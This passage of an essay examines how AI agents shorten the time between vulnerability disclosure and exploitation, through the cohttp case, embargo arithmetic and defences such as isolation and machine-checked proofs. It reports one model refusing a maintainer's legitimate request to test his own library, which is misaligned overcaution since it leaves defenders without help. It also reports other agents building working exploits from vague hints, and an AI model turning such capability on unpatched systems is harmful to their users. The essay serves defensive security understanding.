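Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that could let outsiders read files they shouldn't see. Before studying the proposed fix, he gave an AI agent the affected code and a rough description of the kind of problem to look for. Claude Fable's safeguards blocked the request, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws and built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute.

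Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly so that other programmers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He had expected review and release to take a week or two.

Only the first of these two findings concerns a rumour. It shows that a rough description was enough for an agent that had the published source code and a specific part of it to search. Someone who hears only that "cohttp has a problem" would have more to do. The second finding concerns a public fix, which reveals far more than a rumour. The timing could be partly a coincidence, because automated programs try this familiar type of attack on websites all the time, although Madhavapeddy says the requests matched the exact pattern.

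An older experiment he cites better shows how much a description helps. Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) with the published description and one (7 percent) without it. Those descriptions were official and fairly detailed, so the experiment doesn't show how vague a hint can be before it stops helping.

The arithmetic for leaked code also applies to embargoes. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw each day (this rate and the next are invented). Over 90 days, the total chance is about 9 percent, which many maintainers would accept to get a careful fix. If agents and rumours raise the daily chance to 2 percent, the total rises to 84 percent over 90 days, but is only 13 percent over a week. A short embargo could therefore still be worthwhile when a long one isn't.

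### Changing the rules of disclosure

Madhavapeddy's proposals all aim to shorten the time when attackers know about a flaw but users can't yet fix it. A reader posting as KC lists three of them in the comments on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026).

Maintainers could develop fixes in private and publish them only with the finished release. This would have hidden Madhavapeddy's fix until the release, but he had posted it so that more people would check it. Fewer people review a private fix, and models still write many faulty patches.

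Projects could also release new versions continuously, so that fixes spend less time waiting for a scheduled release. Google can update Chrome frequently because it controls how the browser updates itself. But a library like cohttp is part of other people's programs, and they each have to build and install a new version.

The last proposal, virtual patching, puts a filter in front of a server to block requests that look like the attack until the flaw is fixed. Companies that carry web traffic can install one for many customers at once. But the filter has to recognise every form of the attack, and anyone who can study its rules may learn what the flaw is.

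Another commenter, Clive Robinson, raised a problem that none of these changes solves. A warning vague enough to reveal nothing would be useless to the people it is meant for. Even if the warning stays secret, outsiders may notice a team suddenly working on one part of its program.

Maintainers also have less time for each report than before. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. The official identification numbers for flaws, which used to arrive in two or three days, were taking three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood had to release fixes without them. If every embargo were cut to a week, maintainers who are already falling behind would have to work faster.

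The refusal hindered Madhavapeddy as a defender, since he needed to test his own library and had no special access to Anthropic's restricted models. He used DeepSeek instead, and an attacker could have done the same.

### Defences that still work after disclosure

Owners can rely less on secrecy by using protections that work even when the attacker has read the code. The table shows how four of them apply to the Cubby's missing length check.

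| Defence | Effect on the Cubby's flaw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Removes the flaw soon after someone reports it | Attacks that come before the patch |
| Memory-safe language | Stops a long entry from spilling into other memory | Mistakes in the program's logic |
| Isolation | Keeps a hijacked keypad program from opening doors | Damage within the keypad program |
| Machine-checked proof | Shows that no entry the proof covers can cause a spill | Anything the proof doesn't cover |

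Patching quickly is easiest for owners who run the software themselves. Discourse can update every forum it hosts within hours, but a vendor whose product runs on a customer's premises relies on the customer to get the patch installed. A quick patch also doesn't help if it leaves the flaw in place.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and OCaml, in ordinary use, automatically keep a program within the memory it has reserved. Cohttp is written in OCaml, but its flaw concerned which files a visitor may read, so the language didn't prevent it. The gym's missing check could occur in any language. Rewriting a large old program also takes years and can introduce new mistakes.

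Isolation limits what an intruder gains from each remaining flaw. The Cubby's makers could put the keypad program and the lock control in separate compartments, and allow the keypad program only to query whether a code is valid. An attacker who takes over the keypad program would then need a second flaw to open a door. This separation can be a hard barrier, but only if the code that enforces it is sound.

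A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property, with every step verifiable by a computer. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the central part of one small operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it had found.

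Proving that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is probably the most promising answer to AI analysis, because the models that make flaws easier to find can also make these proofs easier to produce. Publishing the program and its proof doesn't weaken the result. But each proof covers only what it states. For one library used with RISC-V processors, Claude proved that test programs that do one thing at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A proof about memory would also have missed the gym's flaw. To catch it, somebody would have had to add the requirement that only the owner of a reservation can cancel it.

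An owner can use all of these defences without publishing code. A closed-source company that proves, isolates and patches its own programs has less to lose if somebody steals them.

### Systems that can't use them

Many older systems can't use most of these defences. Schneier points out that the makers of internet-connected devices often have no security team to write updates, and that some old products can't accept a patch at all. MIFARE Classic cards are one example.

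Other systems can be patched, but not quickly. A hospital can't install a patch in an infusion pump an hour after a model writes it. A reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that safety-regulated industries have to put every change through a long approval process, and expected the rules to take years to change.

Proofs and memory-safe rewrites normally start from the source code. If a manufacturer has gone out of business or lost the code, the hospital has only the binary, just as an attacker does. The hospital could ask a model to reconstruct the source, but it would have to show that the reconstruction behaves exactly like the original before using it on patients.

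Owners of such equipment can still isolate it, as the US agencies advised for the Siemens controllers. Retiring it, as GDS recommends, is sensible for a forgotten website but expensive for an MRI machine that still works. A building manager could unplug the network cable from an old Cubby that no longer gets updates, but a thief could still type forty digits on the keypad.
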